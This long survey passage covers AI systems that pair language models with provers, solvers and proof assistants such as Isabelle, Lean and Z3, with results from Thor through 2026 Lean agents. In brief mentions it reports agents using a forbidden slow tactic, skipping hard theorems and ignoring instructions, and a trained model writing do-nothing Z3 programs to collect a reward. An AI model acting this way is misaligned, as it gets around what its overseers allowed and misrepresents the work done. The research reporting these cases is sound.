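Researchers have tried several ways to decide when a model should call the prover. In Thor, from 2022, the model writes an Isabelle proof one step at a time, and calling Sledgehammer is one of the steps it can choose. To teach the model when to do this, Jiang and colleagues tried Sledgehammer at each point in the human proofs in the training data. Wherever it succeeded, they replaced the human's step with a special word that means "call Sledgehammer". The model learned to produce this word in similar situations, and Thor then ran Sledgehammer.

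Thor also kept a queue of unfinished proofs and always continued the one whose steps the model had rated most probable. It stopped after 300 requests to the model or 500 seconds. On 3,000 theorems from Isabelle's libraries, the model alone proved 39.0% and Sledgehammer alone 25.7%. At least one of the two proved 48.8%, while Thor proved 57.0%. The extra 8.2 percentage points came from theorems that needed both, typically because the model had to make a few steps before Sledgehammer could finish.

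Jiang, Welleck and colleagues (2022) moved the planning to the beginning in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, a system they tested on high-school competition problems. A person or a language model first writes an ordinary proof in English. A second model, guided by a few examples, turns it into an Isabelle skeleton with gaps. Sledgehammer and 11 simpler tactics then try to close every gap, and the attempt fails if any gap stays open.

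One of the problems asks for a proof that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a. The English proof has one idea, which is to start from the square of a − 5/28. A square is never negative, so:

0 ≤ (a − 5/28)² = a² − (10/28)a + (5/28)²

Multiplying by 28 gives 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 25/28, and the result follows because 25/28 is less than 1. Each of these lines is a claim in the skeleton, and the automated tools fill in its proof. They only have to check the algebra, not find the number 5/28.

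The automated tools solved 20.9% of 244 test problems when they received each problem whole. With skeletons based on human proofs they solved 39.3%, and with skeletons based on a language model's proofs 38.9%. The comparison favours the skeletons somewhat, because the system could try up to 100 of them per problem. But human and machine drafts gave nearly equal results, so the method did not depend on having a human proof. A draft could also contain errors, as long as it led to a good skeleton.

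### Adding points to a geometry diagram

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind presented in 2024, uses the language model for a narrower task. It alternates between the model and a deduction engine, a program that applies fixed rules of geometry to a diagram until it can derive nothing more. If the theorem is among the results, the proof is complete. Otherwise the model adds something to the diagram, such as a new point, and the engine runs again.

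Suppose a triangle ABC has equal sides AB and AC, and the goal is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. If the model adds the midpoint D of BC, the engine can compare the triangles ABD and ACD. They have three pairs of equal sides, so the angles at B and C are equal. The proof depends on D, which is not in the theorem's statement. The engine could not try every possible new point, because a diagram allows infinitely many.

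The training data came from the engine. The researchers generated random diagrams, let the engine derive facts about them and worked backwards to find which points each proof used. Some of these points were needed to prove the fact but not to state it. They served as examples of useful additions, so the model could learn without human proofs. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, while the engine alone solved 14.

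Its successor, AlphaGeometry2, solved 42 of 50 problems in 2025. It used a stronger language model and a much faster engine, and ran several parallel searches that could share the facts they had proved. Both systems write in a specialised geometry language rather than Lean or Isabelle. A small set of rules covers most of the reasoning in that language, so the method does not transfer directly to other parts of mathematics.

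### Calling the prover after the model gets stuck

A system can also have the model write a complete proof first, then use the prover to repair it. Lu and colleagues built such a system, PALM, for Rocq. It runs the model's proof line by line and applies simple repair rules when a line fails. If these rules don't work, it goes back to earlier goals and tries CoqHammer on them. In 2024, PALM proved 40.4% of 10,842 theorems, while GPT-3.5 without PALM proved 3.7% in a single attempt.

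*IsabeLLM* (Jones and Knottenbelt, 2026) also gives the language model feedback on its proof. The system tries Sledgehammer on each line that Isabelle rejects, then returns any lines that still fail to the language model, with their error messages. Jones and Knottenbelt used it to help verify a simplified model of Bitcoin's consensus protocol, which represents competing versions of the blockchain as branches of a tree. One lemma states that no tree in a set is taller than the tallest one. The language model wrote a proof by induction over the list of trees and split the main step into two cases. One line of the proof failed, and Sledgehammer repaired it.

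*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a much larger project, the Isabelle correctness proofs for seL4, the core of an operating system. The proofs took about 20 person-years and run to more than 100,000 lines for about 10,000 lines of program code. Many of them depend on tactics and lemmas that exist only in the seL4 project, and general-purpose models often misuse these.

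Their system searches through possible proofs in five stages:

1. A language model with seven billion weights, trained on seL4 proofs, suggests 128 next steps for each of up to five unfinished proofs.
2. Isabelle tries every step. If it rejects one, the system looks for a similar lemma name that does exist, or tries the same lemmas with a different tactic.
3. Other Isabelle tools search for counterexamples to the remaining goals. The system drops any goal that turns out to be false, along with duplicates.
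4. It ranks the surviving proofs by the average log-probability of their steps, and continues with the best ones.
5. If the search ends without a proof, the system sends the 16 highest-ranked unfinished proofs to Sledgehammer, with a limit of 60 seconds.

The third stage can save a lot of work. For one theorem about adding signed numbers, the model generated 8,445 steps. About 44% of them led to duplicates, and just over half of the rest led to goals with counterexamples, which left about a quarter of the original steps to explore.

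The system saves Sledgehammer for the end because calling it at every step would take too long. Even a failed search may have broken the theorem into goals that Sledgehammer can prove. One example is a lemma that if one access right refers to the same object as a second, then the second refers to the same object as the first. The model split the problem into cases according to the kind of access right and simplified them. Sledgehammer then proved the remaining cases with one-line proofs.

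The system built by He and colleagues proved 77.6% of the test theorems, whereas Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3%. On parts of seL4 that the researchers had kept out of the training data, the system still proved 69.8%. Much of this came from the trained model, which proved about 60% in a search without Sledgehammer. In one successful proof, the model wrote all 29 steps itself. However, the system proved only about a fifth of the theorems whose human proofs have more than ten lines.

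### Agents that can use a hammer, and a textbook that relied on one

Current models can work for hours in a proof assistant, editing files, reading errors and choosing their own tools. If given a hammer, though, they may use it badly or not at all. *Formalization and Automated Reasoning in the Age of LLMs* (Kaliszyk, 2026) describes an experiment in which four agents worked on algebraic topology in Megalodon, a small proof assistant, and none of them used its automation.

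In *Just Type It in Isabelle!*, Kappelmann, Schäffeler and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 access to Sledgehammer and to tools for searching the library and inspecting unfinished proofs. They asked the agent to verify a method that Isabelle uses to print formulas without losing type information. It turned a human expert's written proof into 1,938 lines of Isabelle for $139, and a proof written by another AI agent into 2,071 lines for $140. The researchers had told it to build its proofs gradually, but it routinely wrote long proofs in one go and then fixed the errors. They list better use of tools such as Sledgehammer as one way to reduce the cost.

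The topology project of Bryant, Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues required its AI agents to use the hammer. The agents wrote all the code for translating the general topology chapters of a standard textbook by James Munkres into Isabelle. In July 2026 Kaliszyk reported a snapshot of 78,277 lines and 693 proved statements after 19 active days. The finished version took 24 active days and has 85,472 lines, 806 proved statements and no gaps.

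ChatGPT 5.2 did the first part of the work and Claude Opus 4.6 the second. Both tended to write a tactic immediately after every claim. This caused trouble because some Isabelle tactics try thousands of library rules, and a single careless command can run for minutes. After repeated failures, the researchers imposed a strict procedure:

1. The agent writes the skeleton of a proof and marks every step as a gap.
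2. Isabelle checks that the skeleton is well formed, which is quick because there is nothing to prove yet.
3. The agent requests Sledgehammer for all the gaps, with a limit of ten seconds each.
4. Isabelle processes the whole file once and collects the suggested proofs.
5. The agent inserts the fastest proof for each gap.
6. If a gap remains, the agent divides it into smaller claims and repeats the process.

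Isabelle marks a gap with the word "sorry", so the researchers call this the sorry-first method. It differs from *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* mainly in its last step. In the older system, failure to fill a gap ended the attempt, whereas here the agent uses the failure to find where the skeleton needs more detail.

The procedure leads to many short lemmas. One example is the proof of the Baire category theorem, which says roughly that a complete space cannot be built from countably many very thin sets. The main proof has 62 lines, but the whole section, including 21 helper lemmas, has 2,907. Across the project, the typical proof has about 25 lines.

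The agents still needed supervision. In the second phase, people stepped in 129 times, and 59 of these interventions were corrections. The most common reason was that Claude had again used a slow tactic without permission. It also skipped difficult theorems in favour of easy ones. At list prices the second phase would have cost $8,895, but the researchers used a subscription and estimate their actual cost at about $160.

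Bryant and colleagues compare the result with Urban's earlier translation of the same chapters into Megalodon, which produced about 130,000 lines in roughly two weeks but left many gaps. Megalodon also has a hammer, but it does not select premises or reconstruct proofs, so the model had to write almost every detail itself. The Tietze extension theorem, which concerns extending a continuous function from part of a space to all of it, has a main proof of 10,369 lines in Megalodon and 324 in Isabelle. However, much of the Isabelle proof is in helper lemmas, and the whole Isabelle section has 3,597 lines.

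Sledgehammer can account for only part of the difference. Isabelle has a much larger library, the Megalodon project also included the exercises, and the Isabelle project switched to a second model halfway through. The sorry-first rule dates from 24 March 2026, after ChatGPT had proved chapters 2 to 4. The comparison fits the advocates' argument, but a proper test would change only the hammer.

A hammer also cannot check whether the model has stated the right claim. When the researchers reviewed the Isabelle text, they found that its definition of a topology was too weak. A topology on a set is a collection of its subsets, called open sets, that meets certain conditions. The agent had not required the open sets to lie inside the original set, so {1} could count as an open set in a topology on {0}. The theorems were still correct because their other assumptions made up for the omission, but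 some were weaker than the theorems in the textbook. Sledgehammer and the kernel could not detect the error because neither had access to the textbook.

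## The case for language models that write the problem and leave the answer to a solver

A language model that calls a hammer still has to write at least part of a proof. A model can instead translate a question from ordinary language into formulas and let a solver work out the answer. Its only task is then to state the problem correctly, a step that went slightly wrong in the topology project.

In *Logic-LM*, Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) argue that having a language model write the problem and a solver answer it gives each program the work it is good at. A language model that reasons in words may reach a conclusion that does not follow from its own earlier steps, and nothing in its design prevents this. A solver applies fixed rules, so its answer always follows from the formulas it receives. But it cannot read ordinary language, which is ambiguous and can express the same thing in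 many ways, while language models handle this well.

Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *LINC*, add that the model no longer has to do deduction, so long chains of reasoning and irrelevant facts should cause fewer errors. The main drawback, which they acknowledge, is that the formulas must capture everything relevant in the text. It was not clear in advance whether translating a problem would be easier for a model than solving it.

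The model describes the problem and doesn't need to plan the solution. *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) gives the example of a factory that packs exactly 50 widgets into boxes of four and boxes of six. To count the ways to do this, the model only has to write 4x + 6y = 50, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0, where x and y are the numbers of boxes of each size. The solver then finds all four solutions. *SatLM* (2023) calls this declarative prompting. Its model writes the formulas in Python syntax because language models are trained on a lot of Python. It also copies the original wording next to the formulas as comments, which made the translations more accurate.

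### From a puzzle to a verdict

One of Sun and Meel's puzzles concerns experiments by three scientists, Anna, Ben and Clara. Let A, B and C mean that Anna's, Ben's and Clara's experiment succeeds. In shortened form, the puzzle has four conditions:

| Condition | Formula |
|---|---|
| 1. Either Clara succeeds or Anna does not. | C or not A |
| 2. Either Clara succeeds or Ben does not. | C or not B |
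| 3. Either Clara does not succeed or Ben does not. | not C or not B |
| 4. Either Clara succeeds or Ben does. | C or B |

The question is whether all four conditions can hold together. Conditions 2 and 4 require C to be true whether B is true or false. Condition 3 then makes B false, and condition 1 holds whichever value Anna's variable takes. The solver returns "sat", so the answer is yes.

In everyday English, "either … or" often means one or the other but not both. Suppose the model reads condition 2 this way and writes that exactly one of "C" and "not B" is true. B and C must then have the same value. But condition 3 rules out both being true, and condition 4 rules out both being false, so the solver returns "unsat" and the answer changes from yes to no. The solver has made no mistake, and nothing in its output shows that the translation is wrong. If the model misread any one of the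 other three conditions instead, the answer would still be yes, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the translation was correct.

A missing assumption can also change the result. Olausson and colleagues give the example "When a person reads a book, that person gains knowledge", followed by "Harry read the book 'Walden'". The question is whether Harry gains knowledge. The model translated the second sentence as Reads(Harry, Walden), and the prover returned "uncertain" because the formulas lacked two facts that a human reader would hardly notice needing. One is that Harry is a person, which the text leaves unsaid. The other is that *Walden* is a book, which the text does say.

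### The results of 2023

LINC uses a language model to translate each problem into first-order logic ten times, then sends the translations to Prover9, a search prover. It discards translations that Prover9 cannot parse and takes the most common answer among the rest. Olausson and colleagues compared LINC with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step in words, and also chose that method's answer by majority vote over ten attempts.

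On ProofWriter, a set of computer-generated problems with short sentences and explicit rules, GPT-4 answered 98.3% correctly with the prover, about 26 percentage points more than when it reasoned in words. As the necessary proofs grew longer, its accuracy fell when it reasoned in words but stayed close to perfect with the prover. When the models wrote formulas but had to answer without the prover, they did no better than when they answered immediately, so the gain came from the prover and not from writing the problem more precisely.

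The results were different on FOLIO, a set of problems that experts wrote in more natural language. The prover raised the accuracy of StarCoder+, a small open model, from 41.8% to 56.0%, and that of GPT-3.5 from 54.9% to 62.6%. GPT-4 scored 75.3% when it reasoned in words and 72.5% with the prover, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

GPT-4 made different mistakes when it reasoned in words than when it translated problems for the prover. In words, it noted that there was no evidence that platypuses are reptiles, then concluded that the claim was false when it should have answered "uncertain". When translating, it tended to lose information. For example, it turned "Nazi German politician" into a single property, so Prover9 could not derive that the man was German. As a result, LINC answered "true" or "false" less often, but was right more often when it did.

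Pan and colleagues tested Logic-LM on five sets of problems, using four different solvers. On average, it performed 39.2% better than asking the model for an immediate answer and 18.4% better than chain-of-thought prompting. All these results come from models that are very weak by current standards.

### How much the choice of solver mattered in 2024

Each solver has its own input language, and a model may write one much better than another. Lam, Thatikonda and Shareghi (2024), in *A Closer Look at Tool-based Logical Reasoning with LLMs*, tested this by giving four models the same problems with three solvers. Pyke, the least powerful of the three, works with simple facts and if-then rules. The table shows the share of correct answers on ProofWriter problems whose answer could be true, false or unknown:

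| Model | Z3 | Prover9 | Pyke |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.2% | 95.7% | 79.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.9% | 87.0% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 91.0% | 62.5% | 36.7% |
| Command R+ | 87.0% | 56.7% | 51.5% |

No solver was best for every model, and programs failed for different reasons depending on the solver. A quarter of GPT-4o's programs for Z3 did not run, but those that ran were almost always right. Its programs for Pyke nearly always ran, but about a fifth of them gave the wrong answer.

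Small errors can ruin a translation. If a model writes "Jompus" in one formula and "Jompuses" in another, a solver treats them as two unrelated properties or reports an error. When Lam and colleagues repeated SatLM's experiment on ProofWriter, the share of programs that ran fell from 99% to 20%, because GPT-3.5 kept leaving out a bracket. They gave each model one example and no chance to correct its errors, so a system with a repair step would lose less than their figures suggest.

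### Catching translation errors

*Automated Theorem Provers Help Improve Large Language Model Reasoning* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2024) divides translation errors into two kinds. Syntactic errors, such as a wrong symbol or a stray English sentence, prevent the solver from reading the input. Semantic errors, such as misreading "or", produce valid input with the wrong meaning.

Syntactic errors are easier to repair because the solver reports them. Logic-LM returns the error message to the model, together with the faulty formulas and examples of common mistakes, and the model tries again. This doesn't help with a semantic error, which produces no error message.

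Sometimes the solver's answer reveals a semantic error. In a star battle puzzle, the player must place exactly one star in each row and column of a grid, with no two stars touching, even diagonally. In an example from Sun and Meel, the model's first program required a star in every row but also banned stars from every cell, so the solver found no solution. Because the puzzle was known to have a solution, the model inferred that its formulas were wrong. It identified the rule about touching stars as the most likely error, but it also rewrote the rules for rows and columns, and the solver then found the solution. This check would not help in the example of the three scientists, where "no" is a possible answer.

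Contradictory premises are another danger. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a solver would "prove" any claim the model gave it. *Sequent-Prover* therefore counts a claim as proved only if the premises are satisfiable by themselves and become unsatisfiable when the model adds the negated claim. If the premises are compatible with both the claim and its negation, the claim remains uncertain. This test detects a contradictory translation, but not a consistent one that misstates the problem.

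McGinness and Baumgartner use a theorem prover to find semantic errors. They built a parser for the simple English of PrOntoQA, another set of generated problems, and treat its output as the correct translation. The prover checks whether each of the model's formulas follows from that translation. If one does not, the system tries changes such as reversing an implication or adding a "not". For example, it could turn "everything that swims is a cat" back into "every cat swims". It keeps the change that lets the formulas prove the largest number of the original statements. The method reduced semantic errors, but anyone with a reliable parser could send its output straight to the solver. The method is therefore more useful for studying a model's errors than for correcting them in ordinary text.

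Where there is no reference, a system can compare several translations by the same model. Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, treat variation between them as a warning. They record which grammatical constructions a model uses in many SMT programs for the same question. At each point where the grammar allows a choice, they compute the entropy:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p, summed over the possible constructions

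Here p is the share of cases in which the model chose that construction. H is 0 if the model always makes the same choice and 1 if it uses two constructions equally often. The average of H over all such points measures how much the programs vary.

They tested how well this and other measures separate wrong translations from right ones. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. For OpenAI's o3-mini, the average entropy scored 0.93 on ProofWriter and 0.74 on StrategyQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. For the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, the average entropy scored only 0.54 on ProofWriter, while simple agreement between the solver's answers scored 0.74. A trained combination of all the measures did better, scoring 0.76 to 0.99 in four tests. A system could remove 14% to 100% of its errors by declining to answer the most doubtful questions.

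Comparing translations requires a lot of computation, since *Sequent-Prover* reports that it involves sampling hundreds of programs per question. It also cannot detect an error that the model makes every time. If a model always reads "either … or" as exclusive, all its translations will agree even where that reading is wrong.

### Training with a solver in the loop

Systems like Logic-LM use language models without further training. Researchers have since begun to train models to work with solvers, and two systems from October 2026 do this in different ways.

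Sun and Meel trained versions of Qwen3.5 with four and nine billion weights. The models first studied 1,260 generated problems with correct solver programs. They then practised by reinforcement learning on SAT-Bench, a set of yes-or-no puzzles like the one about the three scientists. The reward has four parts:

- **Answer:** 1 if it is right, 0 for "I don't know", and slightly less than −1 if it is wrong. On average, a random guess therefore earns less than admitting ignorance.
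- **Formulas:** 1 if they are logically equivalent to the correct ones.
- **Solver call:** 0.1 if the last program runs and uses the solver library that the task names.
- **Format:** 0.1 if the final answer is readable by the scoring program.

Correct formulas can be rewarded because every SAT-Bench puzzle began as a set of formulas, which a language model then put into words. Z3 compares the formulas a model writes for the puzzle with the original ones by looking for values that satisfy one set but not the other. If there are none, the two sets are equivalent. In the puzzle about the scientists, the model left condition 1 out of its program and still earned the full reward, because the other three conditions already make C true. The exclusive reading of condition 2 would have lost the reward, because when C is true and B is false, the original formulas hold and the misread one does not.

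These are the shares of correct answers on new SAT-Bench puzzles:

| Model | Untrained | After studying examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 19.8% | 43.3% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14.1% | 70.0% | 97.2% |

The untrained scores do not measure how well the models reason in words. Fewer than 20% of the larger model's answers were in the required format, and random guessing would score about 50%. ReTool, a training method that lets a model run code but does not encourage it to use a solver, is a fairer comparison. The larger model reached 83.5% with it.

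Without a reward for correct formulas, the larger model's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 91.2%. It also sometimes wrote programs that only loaded Z3 and printed a message, which was enough to earn the reward for a working solver call. Even with the full reward, only 94.0% of its formulas were equivalent to the correct ones, so at least 3% of its answers were right despite a wrong formula.

The training also helped with other kinds of puzzle. On Enigmata, a collection that includes sudoku and minesweeper, the larger model improved from 33.9% to 59.9%, compared with 47.9% after ReTool training. But most real questions do not come with a correct set of formulas, so this reward is hard to use outside generated puzzles.

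*Sequent-Prover* uses no reference formulas. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, attempts each training problem several times with Z3, and a program sorts the attempts. An attempt counts as "gold" if its final answer is right, Z3 returned a real result, and the formulas are not trivial and contain at least a quarter of the important words in the problem. An attempt with the right answer but weak formulas is "silver", and most others are "rejected". The smaller models first learn to imitate the gold attempts, then to prefer them to the silver and rejected ones.

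The researchers tested three sizes of Qwen model on 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks, with four attempts at each problem:

| Model size | Correct per attempt | All four attempts correct | Solver calls with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 85.6% → 97.0% | 64.1% → 91.7% | 41.3% → 19.0% |
| 9 billion | 94.8% → 97.7% | 85.8% → 93.4% | 26.0% → 14.4% |
| 27 billion | 99.1% → 99.5% | 97.7% → 98.6% | 16.9% → 5.5% |

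Training made the smallest model far more consistent, but the largest had little room to improve. The untrained models also used Z3, so the table shows the benefit of learning to use a solver, not of having one. Many of the benchmarks also test general knowledge or reading. On a trivia question, Z3 can only check whether the facts the model supplied are consistent.

The test for important words checks meaning only weakly, because a formula can contain all the right words and still reverse their relationship. It also added little accuracy. In a smaller experiment on five difficult benchmarks, a model trained on attempts chosen without the checks on wording and triviality got 58.3% right per attempt, compared with 58.5% for a model trained with both checks.

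### Rewarding individual steps

Training with a solver can also improve a model's own reasoning. In *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model writes each step of its reasoning both in words and as a formula. During training, the solver Z3 checks whether each step follows from the premises and whether it adds anything new. After training, the model answers without the solver.

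Suppose Ann, Bea and Cal live in houses 1 to 3, one person in each. Ann lives somewhere to the left of Bea, and Cal lives in house 3. The step "Ann lives in house 1" is valid and new. "Bea does not live in house 1" is valid but not new, because it follows from the previous step and the rule of one person per house. "Bea lives in house 2" is new, because the previous step would also allow house 3. "Bea lives in house 3" contradicts the premises.

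The reward starts from a basic part:

basic = 0.15 · parsed + 0.10 · format + 0.60 · accuracy

If the model's version of the premises is satisfiable, the system adds a part for the steps:

steps = (0.5 + 0.5 · accuracy) · (0.40 · novelty + 0.30 · consistency − 0.15 · contradictions)

Consistency measures whether the steps are compatible with the final answer. Good steps score twice as much if the answer is also right, so a model cannot do well just by making small logical deductions.

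Ali and colleagues trained four models and tested them on three benchmarks. This table shows the share of puzzles solved on ZebraLogic, whose puzzles resemble the one about the houses but are usually much larger. The second column gives the better of two versions that received no reward for individual steps:

| Model | Untrained, in words | Trained on answers only | Trained with step rewards | Logic-LM |
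|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11.1% | 38.6% | 54.0% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 24.0% | 67.3% | 73.7% | 21.4% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 7.1% | 49.0% | 55.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.4% | 70.9% | 77.9% | 22.9% |

Most of the improvement over the untrained models came from training on answers. Step rewards added 6 to 15 percentage points. Without the novelty part of these rewards, the 4B model solved only 61.4% of the puzzles, fewer than with no step rewards at all, and its successful solutions took 35 steps on average instead of 22. The untrained models' low scores may be partly due to the limit of 8,192 tokens per output, which is short for reasoning models.

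The last column is relevant to Olausson and colleagues' question about translation. Qwen3-8B solved more than twice as many puzzles by reasoning in words as by translating them for Logic-LM. On Knights and Knaves, where the task is to work out who is lying, all four models scored above 50% in words and below 10% with Logic-LM. Writing the formulas can therefore be harder than solving the puzzle for a small model without special training.

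### What strong reasoning models gain

The most direct evidence on stronger models dates from 2025. Ganguly and colleagues compared answers in words with answers from Z3, using the same models for both:

| Model | ProofWriter, in words | ProofWriter, with Z3 | FOLIO, in words | FOLIO, with Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 88.9% | 94.2% | 94.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.2% | 49.4% | 92.5% | 52.0% |
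| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.6% | 58.0% | 93.3% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49.0% | 66.6% | 90.1% | 56.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 40.6% | 75.4% | 90.2% | 73.2% |

Of the two reasoning models, o3-mini gained five points from the solver on ProofWriter and DeepSeek-R1 lost 45. On FOLIO, all five models did much worse with Z3. This fits the Harry example, since a model that reasons in words can use an obvious fact without stating it, but a translation has to include it.

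The 2026 results suggest that writing valid formulas is no longer the main obstacle. Before training, the 27-billion-weight model in *Sequent-Prover* got 99.1% of its attempts right while using Z3. Training still raised the share of problems it solved in all four attempts from 78.5% to 92.0% on AR-LSAT, a set of puzzles from law school admission tests.

A solver may also let a small model compete with a much larger one on suitable problems. On SAT-Bench, Sun and Meel's trained nine-billion-weight model scored 97.2%, compared with 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna, neither of which had this training. On the more varied Enigmata puzzles, the two larger models scored 72.5% and 70.9%, and the small model scored 59.9%. Neither *Sequent-Prover* nor SAT-RL compares a leading model with and without a solver on the same problems, so it is uncertain how much the strongest models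 gain from one. The case for a solver is strongest when a problem states all its conditions and has too many combinations to work through in words.

### Writing loop invariants for Dafny and Verus

Translation is less risky when ordinary software does it. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, both turn a program and its specification into formulas for an SMT solver. A language model can help by writing loop invariants, statements that hold before and after every pass through a loop. The solver usually needs them because it cannot check each pass separately when a loop may repeat any number of times.

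Take a program that starts with i = 0 and s = 0. While i is less than n, it adds 1 to i and 2 to s. The specification says that if n is not negative, s = 2n at the end. A suitable invariant is "s = 2i and i ≤ n", and the solver checks three things:

1. **Start:** the invariant holds at first, because 0 = 2 · 0 and 0 ≤ n.
2. **Step:** if the invariant holds and i < n, it still holds after one more pass, because s + 2 = 2(i + 1) and i + 1 ≤ n.
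3. **End:** when the loop stops, i is no longer less than n. Together with i ≤ n, this gives i = n, so s = 2n.

If the model writes only "s = 2i", the third check fails. The solver can return the counterexample n = 3, i = 4 and s = 8, which satisfies the incomplete invariant but not the specification. The program never reaches these values, but they show that the model needs to add an upper limit on i.

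A bad invariant can make verification fail, but it cannot make a wrong program pass, because the solver also checks the invariant. In the puzzle about the scientists, by contrast, the solver could not check what the model wrote. The specification still has to be right, and if a model writes that too, it can again state the wrong problem.

The new training methods have hardly been tried on this task. *Sequent-Prover*'s training data include a few problems from DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs, and from Code2Inv, which concerns loop invariants, but none of its 37 test benchmarks involves verifying a program.

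## The case for a proof checker alone, and what a search prover still adds

A solver helps most when the language model that calls it reasons badly. Models now reason much better than they did in 2022 and 2023, when researchers designed Thor and Logic-LM. Some researchers therefore think a strong model can write whole proofs by itself and needs little more than a kernel to reject the faulty ones.

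The kernel is still necessary because a wrong proof can look convincing. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, point out that an expert has to review every proof a model writes in English, and that one missed mistake can invalidate everything built on it. In Lean, the kernel rejects a faulty proof, and the model only has to try again.

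A practical argument against building anything more elaborate is that Lean and its library change often, so a system trained for one version can soon be out of date. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* argues that a simple program around a general-purpose model works with any version and improves whenever the model does. *OEIS Open* similarly suggests giving a model simple tools and letting it choose how to use them.

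### From single steps to whole proofs

An early example is GPT-f, which Polu and Sutskever (2020) presented in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*. It wrote proofs in Metamath, a proof assistant so simple that its checker needs only a few hundred lines of code. Metamath has no tactics that search for proofs. Every step applies one known theorem, with particular terms in place of its variables.

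Even 3 + 2 = 5 takes several steps to prove in Metamath's library. The proof starts from the rule that if A = B and B = C, then A = C. Here A is 3 + 2 and C is 5, but whoever writes the proof has to choose B. The library uses 4 + 1, which leaves two smaller goals, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5. The second is Metamath's definition of 5. The term 4 + 1 appears nowhere in the original goal. Polu and Sutskever thought traditional provers were weak at inventing such terms and that a language model might do better.

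GPT-f kept a list of open goals and always worked on the one it had reached by the most probable steps. It suggested 32 steps for that goal, and the checker discarded the invalid ones. In the final test it proved 56.2% of about 1,000 theorems it had not trained on, compared with 21.2% for the best earlier system. Metamath's maintainers added some of its shorter proofs to their library.

Working without tactics also had drawbacks. GPT-f had to learn to prove facts such as 11 × 22 = 242 digit by digit, whereas other proof assistants can prove them with a single tactic. Polu and Sutskever therefore generated extra training proofs for arithmetic. They also note that a Metamath proof is typically 10 to 20 times as long as the informal text, compared with one to three times in Lean or Rocq.

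Google DeepMind's AlphaProof works in Lean, where it can use tactics. It also searches through possible proof steps, which it learned to choose by reinforcement learning. In 2024 it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that, among newer systems, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, and AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12.

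Many of these newer systems write a complete proof, read Lean's response and revise the proof, instead of searching one step at a time. By January 2026, such agents dominated the leaderboard of PutnamBench, a collection of 672 Putnam problems in Lean. The leader, Aleph Prover, had solved 668 of them at an average cost of $68. Its developers have not published its design.

### Drafts, error messages and revisions

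The agent in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* reduces this method to a short loop:

1. The model reads the theorem, its previous attempt, Lean's response to that attempt and its own notes. It can search Lean's library and the web, then writes a proof.
2. Lean tries to compile the proof and returns any errors. If the model has left a gap, Lean reports what remains to be proved there.
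3. If there are no errors or gaps, a second model checks that the first has not changed the theorem or exploited a loophole.
4. If the proof fails either check, the model updates its notes and tries again, up to 50 times in all.

The agent's instructions illustrate this with the theorem n + 0 = n. In the example, the model first tries a tactic that simplifies the goal, but this does not finish the proof. It then tries induction and leaves both cases as gaps so that Lean reports the two goals. On the third attempt, it fills both gaps, but Lean cannot find one of the lemmas the model used. The model then drops the induction and proves the theorem with *omega*, a tactic for simple whole-number arithmetic.

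The researchers tested how much each part of the loop contributes on 100 PutnamBench problems. When a model wrote 20 independent proofs without feedback, at least one was correct for only about 5% of the problems, whichever model they used. Returning Lean's error messages improved results the most, followed by adding memory. Memory worked best when the model kept its own notes, which led to 7% more proofs at 20% lower cost than a record of the last five attempts. Search tools helped less.

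These results qualify the idea that a model needs only a kernel. With a kernel that only accepted or rejected finished proofs, the model would stay close to the 5% result. Most of the benefit comes from the rest of Lean, which reports where a proof went wrong and what remains to be proved.

With Claude Opus 4.5, the minimal agent solved 54.7% of PutnamBench in a single run per problem. Hilbert, a more complex system that combines a general model with a specialised Lean prover, solved 55.9% but used about 1,880 million tokens per problem, compared with the agent's 4.2 million. On LeanCat, a set of category theory theorems, the agent proved 59%, while the same model without the loop proved 12% with four attempts.

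More elaborate systems can do better. Seed-Prover 1.5, which was trained for Lean, solved 87.9% of PutnamBench, though with far more computation. The choice of model also matters. In the minimal agent, Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as Gemini models, which often tried to load parts of Lean's library that did not exist in the current version. This mistake caused 56% of Gemini 3 Flash's errors but at most 1.1% of each Claude model's errors.

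### Open problems

Competition problems have known solutions, so they cannot show whether a model can prove something new. Tsoukalas and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested four versions of an agent on open problems. In the basic version, several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro write and revise Lean proofs independently. The second version can also call AlphaProof to fill gaps. In the third, the copies share a collection of partial proofs, which a cheaper model ranks by how promising they seem. The full version has both additions.

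The researchers ran the full version on all 353 problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators that had a Lean statement available in early February 2026. It solved nine, for a few hundred dollars each. It also resolved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

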